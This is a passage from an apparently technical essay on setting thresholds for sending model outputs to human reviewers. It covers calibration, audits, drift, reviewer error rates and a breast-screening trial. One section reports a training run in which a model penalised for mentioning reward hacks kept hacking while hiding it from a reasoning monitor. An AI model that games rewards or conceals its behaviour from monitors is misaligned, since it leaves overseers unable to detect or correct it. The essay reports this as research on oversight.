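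Each model's threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time, estimated by fitting a straight line to its escalation rates. The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. For a threshold above 100%, the fitted line implies that the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were certain to be right. No error cost can justify that, because acting on a prediction that is certain to be right carries no risk of error. Model size didn't explain the differences in any simple way.

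They then removed the fact about accuracy from the prompts, so each model had to use its own estimate. To infer that estimate, they found the stated accuracy at which the model had escalated equally often. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). The method is indirect, because it assumes that a model's own estimate affects escalation just as an accuracy stated in the prompt does. Some models also escalated more at certain higher accuracies than at lower ones, which makes the inferred estimates less reliable.

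GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of Wikipedia comment. If a company wanted to escalate whenever accuracy was below 75%, then by the second theorem the effective threshold for those loan applications would be 113%, so the model would escalate all of them. The effective threshold for those comments would be 48%, so the model would act on nearly all of them.

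DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested whether prompts could improve the decisions. They supplied the accuracy again and set the cost of an error at four times the cost of an escalation, which makes 75% the best threshold. The table shows how often two models made the lower-cost choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| States the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
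| Allows more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both changes. With more reasoning alone, its predictions improved but it escalated less, so it acted too often. The runs with more reasoning used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their results are less precise.

Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers gave even better results. Each answer took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The tuned model made the lower-cost choice in at least 98% of cases in every main test, including tests on film preferences, which it hadn't seen in training.

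The prompt gave the tuned model its accuracy, however. Without that figure, its score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. These guesses do little harm when one error is as bad as 50 escalations, because the threshold is then 98% and the model escalates, which is usually right. When one error was as bad as four escalations, the same guesses led the model to act nearly every time, and only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right.

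The model had learned to apply a threshold to a given probability, but not to estimate the probability. For the invoices, an error costs as much as 50 checks, so a model that always estimated its accuracy at around 80% would send all 10,000 readings to the clerks. This kind of fine-tuning is useful if the company can supply an accurate p from another source.

### A second model that predicts errors

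The probability could come from a second model that predicts the first one's mistakes, like the one Bachar and colleagues built for content moderation. They had each language model answer with a single digit that meant "no", "yes", "the evidence is inconclusive" or "the policy doesn't settle this case". Their second model uses the probabilities the language model assigned to the possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it gave one of the last two answers. A ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) combines these into a score, and a calibration step converts the score into a probability that the answer is right.

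They tested nine language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. On the texts, the second model ranked answers better than simpler scores did. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time, compared with 84% for the best simpler score. The results on the videos were mixed, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the second model ranked answers worse than simpler scores did.

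The reported savings depend on a cost formula that appears to contain a mistake. In the notation of the inspection rule, the formula is

L × (wrong answers released) + (c − L) × (wrong answers reviewed) + c × (right answers reviewed)

Bachar and colleagues describe this as the cost relative to always trusting the model. Always trusting the model already costs L for every wrong answer, so releasing a wrong answer adds no relative cost and its term should be zero. The formula instead adds L for each wrong answer released and subtracts L for each one a reviewer catches, which counts the benefit of catching an error twice.

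The mistake halves the threshold. Under the formula, releasing an answer costs pL on average and reviewing it costs c − pL, so the two are equal at p = c/(2L). Since c/L is about 0.64 in their study, the break-even point is about 0.32. Under ordinary accounting, a review by a perfect reviewer costs c, so the break-even point is c/L, or about 0.64.

The published dollar figures fit the printed formula. Always trusting GPT-4o-mini cost $127 for 150 errors in the text test, or about $0.85 per error, so a review cost about $0.54. The second model sent 148 answers to reviewers, which would cost $80 for the reviews alone, yet the reported total is $38. Solving the formula for the number of errors caught, and then counting each error once, gives these results:

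| Method | Reviews | Errors caught | Reported cost | Cost with each error counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Best simpler score | 331 | about 103 | $132 | about $219 |
| Second model | 148 | about 100 | $38 | about $123 |

The second model found almost as many errors as the simpler score with fewer than half as many reviews, and this advantage doesn't depend on the cost formula. But the saving compared with releasing everything shrinks from $89 to about $4. About 68% of the reviewed answers were wrong, barely above the break-even rate of 64%. For the other six language models in the text test, the same calculation gives costs of about $128 to $164, so reviewing saved nothing. Bachar and colleagues chose their thresholds with the printed formula, and the correct formula would have selected fewer answers for review.

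Their test of other cost ratios also contains figures that can't all be right. They kept the threshold fixed and raised the cost of a review from 0.4 times the cost of an error to 0.64 and then 0.9 times. The reported relative cost for GPT-4o-mini went from 78 to 38 to 178. If the same answers go to reviewers, raising the cost of a review can't lower the total cost.

The mix of cases in the training data can also make the probabilities inaccurate. Because errors were rare, Bachar and colleagues removed many of the right answers before training. A model trained on such a sample overstates p unless somebody corrects for the removal. If only one right answer in four remains, the odds of an error in the sample are four times the real odds. A stated p of 0.20 means odds of 0.25, so the real odds are 0.0625 and the real p is about 0.06. A company can make this correction, or choose the threshold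 by testing different values on cases with the usual share of errors.

Bachar and colleagues also found that asking the language models to reason step by step inflated their confidence and worsened their calibration. More reasoning improved the escalation decisions in the previous study, but the prompt in that study supplied the accuracy. Reasoning may help a model use a probability it is given, but not estimate one itself.

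### When the more accurate model is worth less

A company that chooses between models usually compares their accuracy. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, argue that this is a poor guide when people handle the doubtful cases. They measure the value of a model per case as

V = (1 − ρ)(α − k(1 − α))

Here ρ is the share of cases where the model withholds its answer, and α is its accuracy on the rest. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −k, and a withheld one is worth 0. A model with a negative value is therefore worse than no model.

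A calibrated model should answer when its probability of being right exceeds k/(k + 1). This is equivalent to the inspection rule. Compared with inspecting an output, releasing a right one saves c and releasing a wrong one loses L − c, so k = (L − c)/c and k/(k + 1) = 1 − c/L. Sayin and colleagues derive the formula by setting the accuracy of all released answers equal to the threshold, but only answers exactly at the threshold have that accuracy. The formula is still correct because those answers determine where the threshold should be.

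When k = 0, a wrong answer carries no penalty beyond the lost benefit of a right one, so the value of a model that answers everything is its accuracy. Sayin and colleagues compared models at values of k up to 10, using tasks such as detecting hate speech and judging whether product reviews were favourable. The table shows two models on reviews of electronics, logistic regression, which is a simple method that usually gives well-calibrated probabilities, and mttri, which is more complex.

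| | Logistic regression | mttri |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 80.8% |
| Value at k = 1 | 0.524 | 0.616 |
| Value at k = 4 | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| Value at k = 10 | 0.033 | −0.580 |
| Value at k = 10 after recalibration | 0.098 | 0 |

The complex model is more accurate than the simple one, and more valuable when errors carry a small penalty. At k = 10, it answers too many cases where it is confidently wrong, and using it is worse than having no model. Recalibration prevents this harm, but only because the model then withholds almost every answer. The simple model can still safely answer some cases.

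Sayin and colleagues recalibrated the models by temperature scaling, which divides all the scores that a model computes for its possible answers by the same number. This makes the model more or less confident without changing its answers. At k = 10, it raised the value of one clickbait detection model from 0.013 to 0.331. But the method has only one adjustable number, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident about some kinds of case and underconfident about others, as GPT-5-mini was. On book reviews, temperature scaling lowered the value of logistic regression at k = 10 from 0.015 to 0.001.

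For the invoices, k is 49, so the model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 0.98. The highest threshold that Sayin and colleagues tested was about 0.91. Calibration probably matters more for the invoices than it did in their tests, because the harm from confident errors grows with k.

### Errors in outputs that nobody checks

The company can check p against the right answers only for the 2,000 doubtful invoices it inspects, not for the 8,000 it releases. If 3% of the released readings were wrong instead of 1%, the inspection records would look the same. As in the setting Saketos and colleagues studied, such an error in p doesn't correct itself.

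Complaints are an unreliable way to find errors in uninspected invoices, because an underpaid supplier will probably write to the company but an overpaid one may not. Results from inspected invoices don't settle whether the model's probabilities are accurate for the uninspected ones either, since a model can be well calibrated at p = 0.10 and p = 0.40 and still be poorly calibrated at p = 0.01.

The company therefore needs to check a random sample of the invoices it would otherwise release. If it wants to test the stated error rate of 1%, it mainly needs to distinguish 1% from 2%, the rate at which checking the whole group starts to save money.

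If the true rate is 2%, the probability of finding no errors in a sample of n invoices is 0.98ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 149, so a clean sample of 149 is good evidence that the rate is under 2%. But if the rate is 1%, a sample of that size has no errors only 22% of the time, so the company would usually turn down a model whose probabilities were right.

A sample of 1,000 works much better. The company expects 10 errors if the rate is 1% and 20 if it is 2%. It can accept the stated rate if it finds 12 errors or fewer. A model with a 1% error rate passes this test about 79% of the time, and one with a 2% error rate passes about 4%. These figures assume that the auditors find every error.

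At 100 invoices a day, the audit takes ten days and costs 200 a day. Each check prevents an expected loss of 1, so the net cost is about 100 a day. If the true rate is 3%, the company saves 8,000 a day by learning this.

The required sample grows as the threshold falls. If an error costs 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold is 0.002. Distinguishing an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% with the same reliability takes about 10,000 checks. A company with a very low threshold may never have enough data to confirm that its safest outputs are safe enough to release. It could inspect everything until it has enough data, or reduce the loss from an error, for example by requiring a second approval for large payments.

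An audit also lets the company estimate the overall error rate, as long as it weights the results. If it checks all 2,000 doubtful invoices and 100 of the 8,000 others, it finds about 406 errors in 2,100 checks, an unweighted rate of 19%. Each of the 100 audited invoices represents 80, so the one error among them counts as 80. Adding the 405 errors from the doubtful group gives 485 in 10,000 invoices, or 4.85%, which is the true rate.

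### Drift

A sample from last month describes this month's invoices only if nothing important has changed. Drift is a change, after calibration, in the cases or in how they relate to the right answers. Drift also invalidates conformal guarantees.

In the earlier example, a large supplier's new layout raised p to 0.40 for 1,000 invoices, so the cost-based rule sent them to the clerks. Suppose instead that the model misreads 40% of them but still gives each one a p of 0.01. No threshold can separate them from the safe invoices, so the company keeps releasing them, and its expected loss rises by 39,000 a day.

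The random audit would reveal this quickly. A day's sample of 100 would contain about six errors instead of one, mostly from the same supplier. Smaller changes take longer to detect. A supplier that sends 50 invoices a day appears in the audit less than once a day on average. If the model misread half of its invoices, the company would lose 2,500 a day, but the audit would find one of these errors only about every three days. It therefore makes sense to check more of the invoices that come from new suppliers or have unfamiliar layouts, even when p is low.

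Sayin and colleagues provide some evidence about unfamiliar cases. They trained models on one category of product reviews, such as books, and tested them on another. At k = 10, several of the more complex models had negative values before recalibration. They also compared larger language models from several years ago. On electronics reviews, SieBERT was right 84.2% of the time and GPT-3 82.0%, but at k = 10 SieBERT's value was −0.705 and GPT-3's was 0.051. Sayin and colleagues attribute this difference in value mostly to calibration.

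These results show that a model's confidence can be badly wrong on a new kind of text. They are weaker evidence of how much harm the change in text did, because Sayin and colleagues don't report the same models' value on the categories they were trained on, where some may also have been overconfident.

A new version of the model also needs a new audit, because a p of 0.01 may correspond to a different error rate than it did in the old version, even if the new version makes fewer errors overall.

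### Scores that a model learns to lower

A score can drift without anyone intending to change it. It can also lose its meaning because training rewards the model for lowering it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google involving reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in training without doing the task as intended. Google penalised this behaviour, and in one training run the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

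According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the same period.

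Suppose a monitor flagged every solution whose reasoning mentioned a hack, and the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. The monitor would flag about 89 of every 100 hacks at the start. By the end, there would be 126 hacks, and it would flag about 80 of them. Someone who looked only at the flags would see a 10% improvement, even though the number of unflagged hacks had roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

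In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is evidence that the penalty caused the silence. But this was one small training run and not part of any production model, so the percentages may be very different elsewhere.

The same thing could happen with the invoices if the company rewarded its model for sending fewer readings to the clerks. The model could earn the reward by reading more accurately or by outputting a lower p. If it learned to output 0.01 for the 1,500 invoices with a true p of 0.10, inspections would fall from 2,000 to 500 a day. The model would appear to have improved, but the daily cost would double to 24,000, as in the example of a biased p.

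In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose a way to use a monitor's results without this side effect. They note that a monitor that is useful early in training may fail to detect hacks later, because penalizing detected hacks teaches the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. Their method confines what the model learns from detected hacks to a designated set of parameters, then removes those parameters after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some hacks that the monitor couldn't detect. They tested only small models and simple monitors.

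A company can still train a model to give better probabilities if the penalty depends on whether the output was actually wrong. The Brier score is one such penalty. It equals (p − y)², where p is the estimated probability of error and y is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right. If a reading has a 0.10 probability of being wrong, an estimate of 0.10 gives an average penalty of 0.090, while an estimate of 0.01 gives 0.098. Unlike a reward for fewer inspections, the Brier score gives the best expected result when the estimate equals the true probability. To calculate the score, the company needs to know which readings were wrong. For invoices it would normally release, it has to get that information from the random audit.

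## Whether reviewers catch the errors sent to them

The benefit of a threshold depends on what reviewers do with the outputs it selects. They can approve a wrong output or change a correct one. The earlier formula can't separate these two mistakes, because its constant residual error means every inspected output is equally likely to be wrong after review.

### Missed errors and spoiled outputs

Let m be the share of wrong outputs that reviewers miss, and let s be the share of right outputs that they spoil. (In this section, s no longer stands for a class probability.) After inspection, an output with error probability p is wrong with probability pm + (1 − p)s. If a spoiled output costs L, like any other error, inspecting costs this much on average:

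c + L[pm + (1 − p)s]

Releasing the output costs pL, so inspection is cheaper when

p > (c/L + s)/(1 − m + s)

If m and s both equal r, the denominator is 1 and the threshold is c/L + r, as before.

The two rates can differ widely in practice. In *Studies of Visual Inspection*, Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973) tested nine experienced inspectors at IBM. Each inspector examined 792 computer chips through a microscope over four half-days, at a normal pace of a few seconds per chip, and 18% of the chips had visible flaws. The inspectors accepted about 23% of the faulty chips and rejected about 2% of the good ones.

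With c/L at 0.02, these rates raise the threshold from 0.02 to 0.04/0.79, or about 0.051. Most of the increase comes from reviewers spoiling 2% of right outputs, which by itself would raise the threshold to 0.039. Missing 23% of errors would by itself raise it only to 0.026. When p is low, right outputs far outnumber wrong ones, so even a small s means many spoiled outputs.

For the invoices, a threshold of 0.051 still selects the same 2,000 readings, but the clerks now miss about 93 of the 405 errors and make about 32 correct readings wrong. This raises the daily cost from 12,000 to about 24,500. Inspecting all 10,000 would cost about 50,200, more than the 48,500 cost of releasing everything. Among the 8,000 safest invoices, the clerks would remove about 62 errors and introduce about 158.

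Assuming that a spoiled output costs L makes sense for a clerk who overwrites a correct amount, but not for the chips, since rejecting a good chip wastes it without putting a faulty one into a computer. If a clerk's false alarm only led to a re-entry costing 20, the threshold would be about 0.031.

The average m also doesn't show the large differences between kinds of error. The inspectors missed 6% of the chips with too little clearance at the edge, but 56% of those where two features touched or one feature was too narrow. Some of the misses were disagreements about the standard. When Schoonard and colleagues left out 27 of the 990 chips because their classification was doubtful, the share of faulty chips accepted fell from 23% to 16.5%.

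A second inspector would help less than if the two made errors independently. All nine inspectors gave the same verdict on 79% of the chips, and Schoonard and colleagues concluded that their judgments were too similar to count as independent. If two inspectors each missed 23% of the faulty chips independently, only about 5% would get past both.

### When errors are rare

Moving the threshold changes the share of errors among the outputs reviewers see, and people search differently when errors are rare. If the clerks check the 500 most doubtful invoices, about half of the readings they see are wrong. If they check 2,000, a fifth are wrong, and if they check all 10,000, fewer than one in twenty is wrong.

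*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched for targets, such as weapons in simulated baggage or signs of disease in medical images, when the targets were present in 40% to 60% of cases and when they were present in at most 30%. When targets were rarer, people were much more willing to answer "absent", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from everything else didn't reliably change.

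The size of this shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Individual experiments have found large effects on misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

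Reviewers who answer "absent" more readily have a higher m but a lower s, so the threshold need not rise. Suppose the chip inspectors demanded more evidence before rejecting a chip but were just as good at seeing flaws. In the standard model, where the evidence for good and for faulty items follows two overlapping bell curves, m might rise from 23% to 41% while s fell from 2% to 0.5%. The threshold would then fall slightly, from 0.051 to 0.042. Costs would rise mainly for the most doubtful outputs. Checking an invoice with p = 0.40 would cost about 18.70 instead of 12.40, including the cost of the errors that remain, while the cost for an invoice with p = 0.10 would barely change.

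Factory inspectors showed a similar pattern. *An industrial study of the effects of feedback and fault density* (1973) analysed ten months of inspections of glass items. The inspectors detected a smaller share of the faults when fewer of the incoming items were faulty, and they seemed to be trying to keep the share of faulty items leaving the factory constant. If the faulty items an inspector misses always make up roughly 2% of the batch, the inspector misses about 10% of the faults when 20% of the batch is faulty, and about 40% when 5% is. If clerks behaved this way, lowering the threshold would send them more errors, but they would miss a larger share of them.

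Faster feedback to the glass inspectors halved the share of faults they missed, although the study compared one group before and after the change, so something else may have contributed. Caruso and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling searchers after every answer whether they were right increased the shift towards answering "absent". When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. The two findings are compatible because the glass inspectors became better at detecting faults, whereas the shift concerns how readily people report a target.

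### What reviewers know about the model's answer

Reviewers may also judge the same output differently depending on what the screen shows them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether an animal was present in each of 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. A model had deferred on all 80 because it was too uncertain, and its best guess was wrong for half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both.

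People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate more. Seeing the model's guess lowered accuracy overall. When people saw a wrong guess without the deferral message, they were right only 41.9% of the time.

Compared with no message, seeing the guess alone lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points where the model was wrong and raised it by 5.1 points where the model was right, so m rose and s fell. Whether to show a guess therefore depends on p. At these rates, hiding it is better when p is above about 0.37, where 8.7p is greater than 5.1(1 − p). The invoice company might show clerks the model's reading when p is 0.10 and hide it when p is 0.40. The 0.37 figure comes from people recruited online who were judging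 very hard photographs, so it probably won't carry over to clerks, but the same calculation would work with their rates.

The experiment also shows why a reviewer's average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on the cases a threshold selects. Volunteers who had labelled photographs for the original wildlife project were individually right about 96% of the time. The experiment's participants, who were different people, were right on only about 60% of the photographs the model had deferred. When they didn't see the model's guess, they were still right more often on photographs the model had got right (66.3%) than on those it had got wrong (50.5%).

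Withholding a doubtful answer avoids misleading the reviewer, but it doesn't restore the decision they would have made without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who treat patients in hospital for acute respiratory failure. The patients could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own treatment. Every clinician first decided three cases alone and then six with an AI system. The researchers randomly chose whether the system showed all its predictions or replaced the doubtful ones with a message that it deferred to the clinician.

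The table gives results for the predictions that the system was supposed to withhold, about 89% of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians still left out more needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Conditions with a visible prediction may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. The cases without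 AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with them.

Based on the first column, clinicians would be expected to leave out 31% of needed treatments when a prediction is withheld, but they left out 42%. The estimate should therefore come from people who have seen the message. The message's effect also has to be measured for each task, because a similar message helped in the wildlife experiment. The model there withheld its whole answer, whereas the clinicians still saw some of the predictions.

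### One radiologist or two

The Swedish MASAI trial in breast screening was a large test of using a model's score to decide how much human attention a case gets. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. In the trial, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

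*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure and an early safety analysis of about 80,000 women. The developers had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. The threshold for a second reading was therefore a limit on the number of second readings rather than a cost-based threshold, and examinations got about 1.1 readings on average instead of two. The actual number of readings, including those at consensus meetings, fell by 44.3%.

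*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover almost 106,000 women. It counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
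| Cancers missed at screening (m) | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| Healthy women recalled (s) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, as it was designed to do. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial doesn't establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but some of it may come from overdiagnosis, which is finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Every additional cancer found at screening, harmful or not, lowers the measured miss rate. Lång and colleagues leave overdiagnosis as a question for further study.

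The lower m isn't due to the threshold alone. Radiologists saw the score of every examination, and for scores of 8 to 10 the system also marked suspicious areas, which they viewed after first looking without the marks. The trial compared two complete procedures, so its results don't separate the effect of the marks from that of the second reading. They do show that radiologists who could see the AI's scores did at least as well overall, despite the risk that a low score would make them less careful.

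The second readings also went to a group where cancer was much more common. In earlier studies of the same system, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in the trial, about one in twenty examinations with that score showed cancer, compared with about one in 160 overall. Given the evidence on rare targets, this may have helped the readers as well as saving them time.

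Results from other trials depend on how they used the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two of them. In one, an AI system replaced one of two radiologists, and detection was about the same (a ratio of 1.04). In the other, a Korean study of single readers, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review calculates a pooled result but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions. None of the three trials' main procedures let the AI clear women without a human reading their mammograms, as the invoice company does when it releases its safest readings without human review. MASAI therefore supports saving second checks but is not evidence for removing the first.

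### When more checks make each check worse

A low threshold sends reviewers more work. If the company doesn't hire more clerks, they have to work faster or let invoices wait. Schoonard and colleagues measured what speed does by pacing the same nine inspectors at several rates:

| Time per chip | Faulty chips accepted | Good chips rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Half the normal time | 29.6% | 1.8% |
| Normal | 23.2% | 2.2% |
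| 1.5 times normal | 16.5% | 2.1% |

Taking two or three times as long as normal brought no further improvement. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) reports similar results in seven studies of different products and gives a method for finding the most economical speed.

The best speed and the best threshold depend on each other. Suppose the invoice company's clerks can check 1,000 invoices a day at the normal pace and have the same error rates as the chip inspectors. Checking the 1,000 most doubtful invoices prevents a loss of about 21,900. Working more slowly, they could check 667 invoices and prevent about the same loss. At twice the normal pace, they could check 2,000 and prevent about 25,600. They would miss a larger share of the errors in the invoices they checked, but they would reach another 1,000 invoices with p = 0.10. If they could already check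 2,000 at the normal pace, rushing would be a mistake, because the additional invoices would all have p = 0.01.

Waiting has a similar effect on c. Each invoice added to a queue can delay others, so the average cost of a check understates what one more check costs. If n is the number of outputs inspected and W is the number of wrong ones among them, the full cost of one more check is

c + n × (increase in c per extra check) + L × W × (increase in m per extra check)

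This sum replaces c in the threshold formula, assuming s stays the same. The second term is the extra delay for everything else in the queue, and the third is the loss from errors that reviewers would have caught if they had less work.

For example, let m be 23% and s be 2%, so that inspecting an invoice with p = 0.10 prevents a loss of 5.90. Suppose that delay adds 0.20 to the cost of every check for each 100 invoices sent that day. The company should stop at 975 invoices, where the average check costs 3.95 but the next one would cost 5.90, including the delay it adds to the others. If the company continued until the average cost reached 5.90, it would inspect 1,950 invoices and lose about 1,900 a day compared with stopping at 975.

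A rising miss rate can matter just as much. Suppose there is no delay, but m has reached 23% at nearly 2,000 checks and rises by one percentage point with every further 100. The clerks are checking about 405 wrong readings, so one more check costs 2 for the clerk's time and about 4.05 in additional missed errors. The total of about 6.05 is slightly more than the 5.90 the check prevents.

In practice, c, m and s all change with the threshold, so the company can't calculate them once and then solve for p. It can estimate all three at several thresholds and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. Lonkar acknowledges that the formula with constant residual error leaves out queueing delay.

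The evidence is less clear on how quickly tiredness raises m than on the effect of speed. The chip inspectors' accuracy didn't change within half-day sessions or across the four sessions. But they were trained and worked at a controlled pace, so the result doesn't show what happens over a full day with a growing backlog.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

Supporters of cost-based thresholds can reply that the rule still works, because a company can measure m and s and recalculate. It can add correct and incorrect readings with known answers to the clerks' queue and count the clerks' mistakes on each kind. Lonkar recommends reporting both rates, along with review time and the share of cases that reviewers leave unresolved.

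Estimating m to within about five percentage points takes around 300 planted errors if the true rate is 23%. Estimating s to within one point takes about 750 right readings if the true rate is 2%. The estimate of s deserves more effort because changing s from 1% to 3% raises the threshold from 0.038 to 0.063, while changing m from 18% to 28% raises it only from 0.048 to 0.054. The extra 1,050 checks would cost about 2,100, and the company could spread them over several weeks.

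Many countries already require airports to use a system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, tells the screener afterwards that the image was a test and records the results. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied whether such tests also change how people search. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of displays. The researchers then added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw these spread through the task, always with a T, while the others saw them in a single block, with a T in only half. Both groups found more of the real Ts than they did without the added displays.

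In later experiments, students searched for two different letters, and planting mostly helped them find the letter that the researchers had planted often. In the last experiment, detection of the rarely planted letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. If the invoice company planted only misplaced decimal points, its clerks might get better at finding those but not much better at finding wrong currencies, and the measured m would be too low for the real mix of errors. Errors found in random audits of released invoices would make better test cases than invented ones.

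Planting errors to measure m therefore usually lowers it too, and m will probably rise again if the company stops. The company should also watch s, because the evidence on false alarms is mixed. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased both detections and false alarms.

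None of these experiments had people check computer code or the actions of AI agents, so a company that reviews such work would need to plant its own errors to measure how many its reviewers catch. A reviewer may spend minutes or hours on one code change, so the catch rates from inspecting a chip for a few seconds don't apply.

Recalculating often doesn't change the decision. With s at 2%, m could rise to 62% before invoices with p = 0.10 stopped being worth checking. With m at 23%, s could rise to about 6%. Rough measurements of m and s are enough in such cases. If the planted errors show that m or s differs greatly between kinds of invoice with the same p, a single corrected threshold won't be enough, and the company will need to compare the model with the reviewer case by case, as deferral does.
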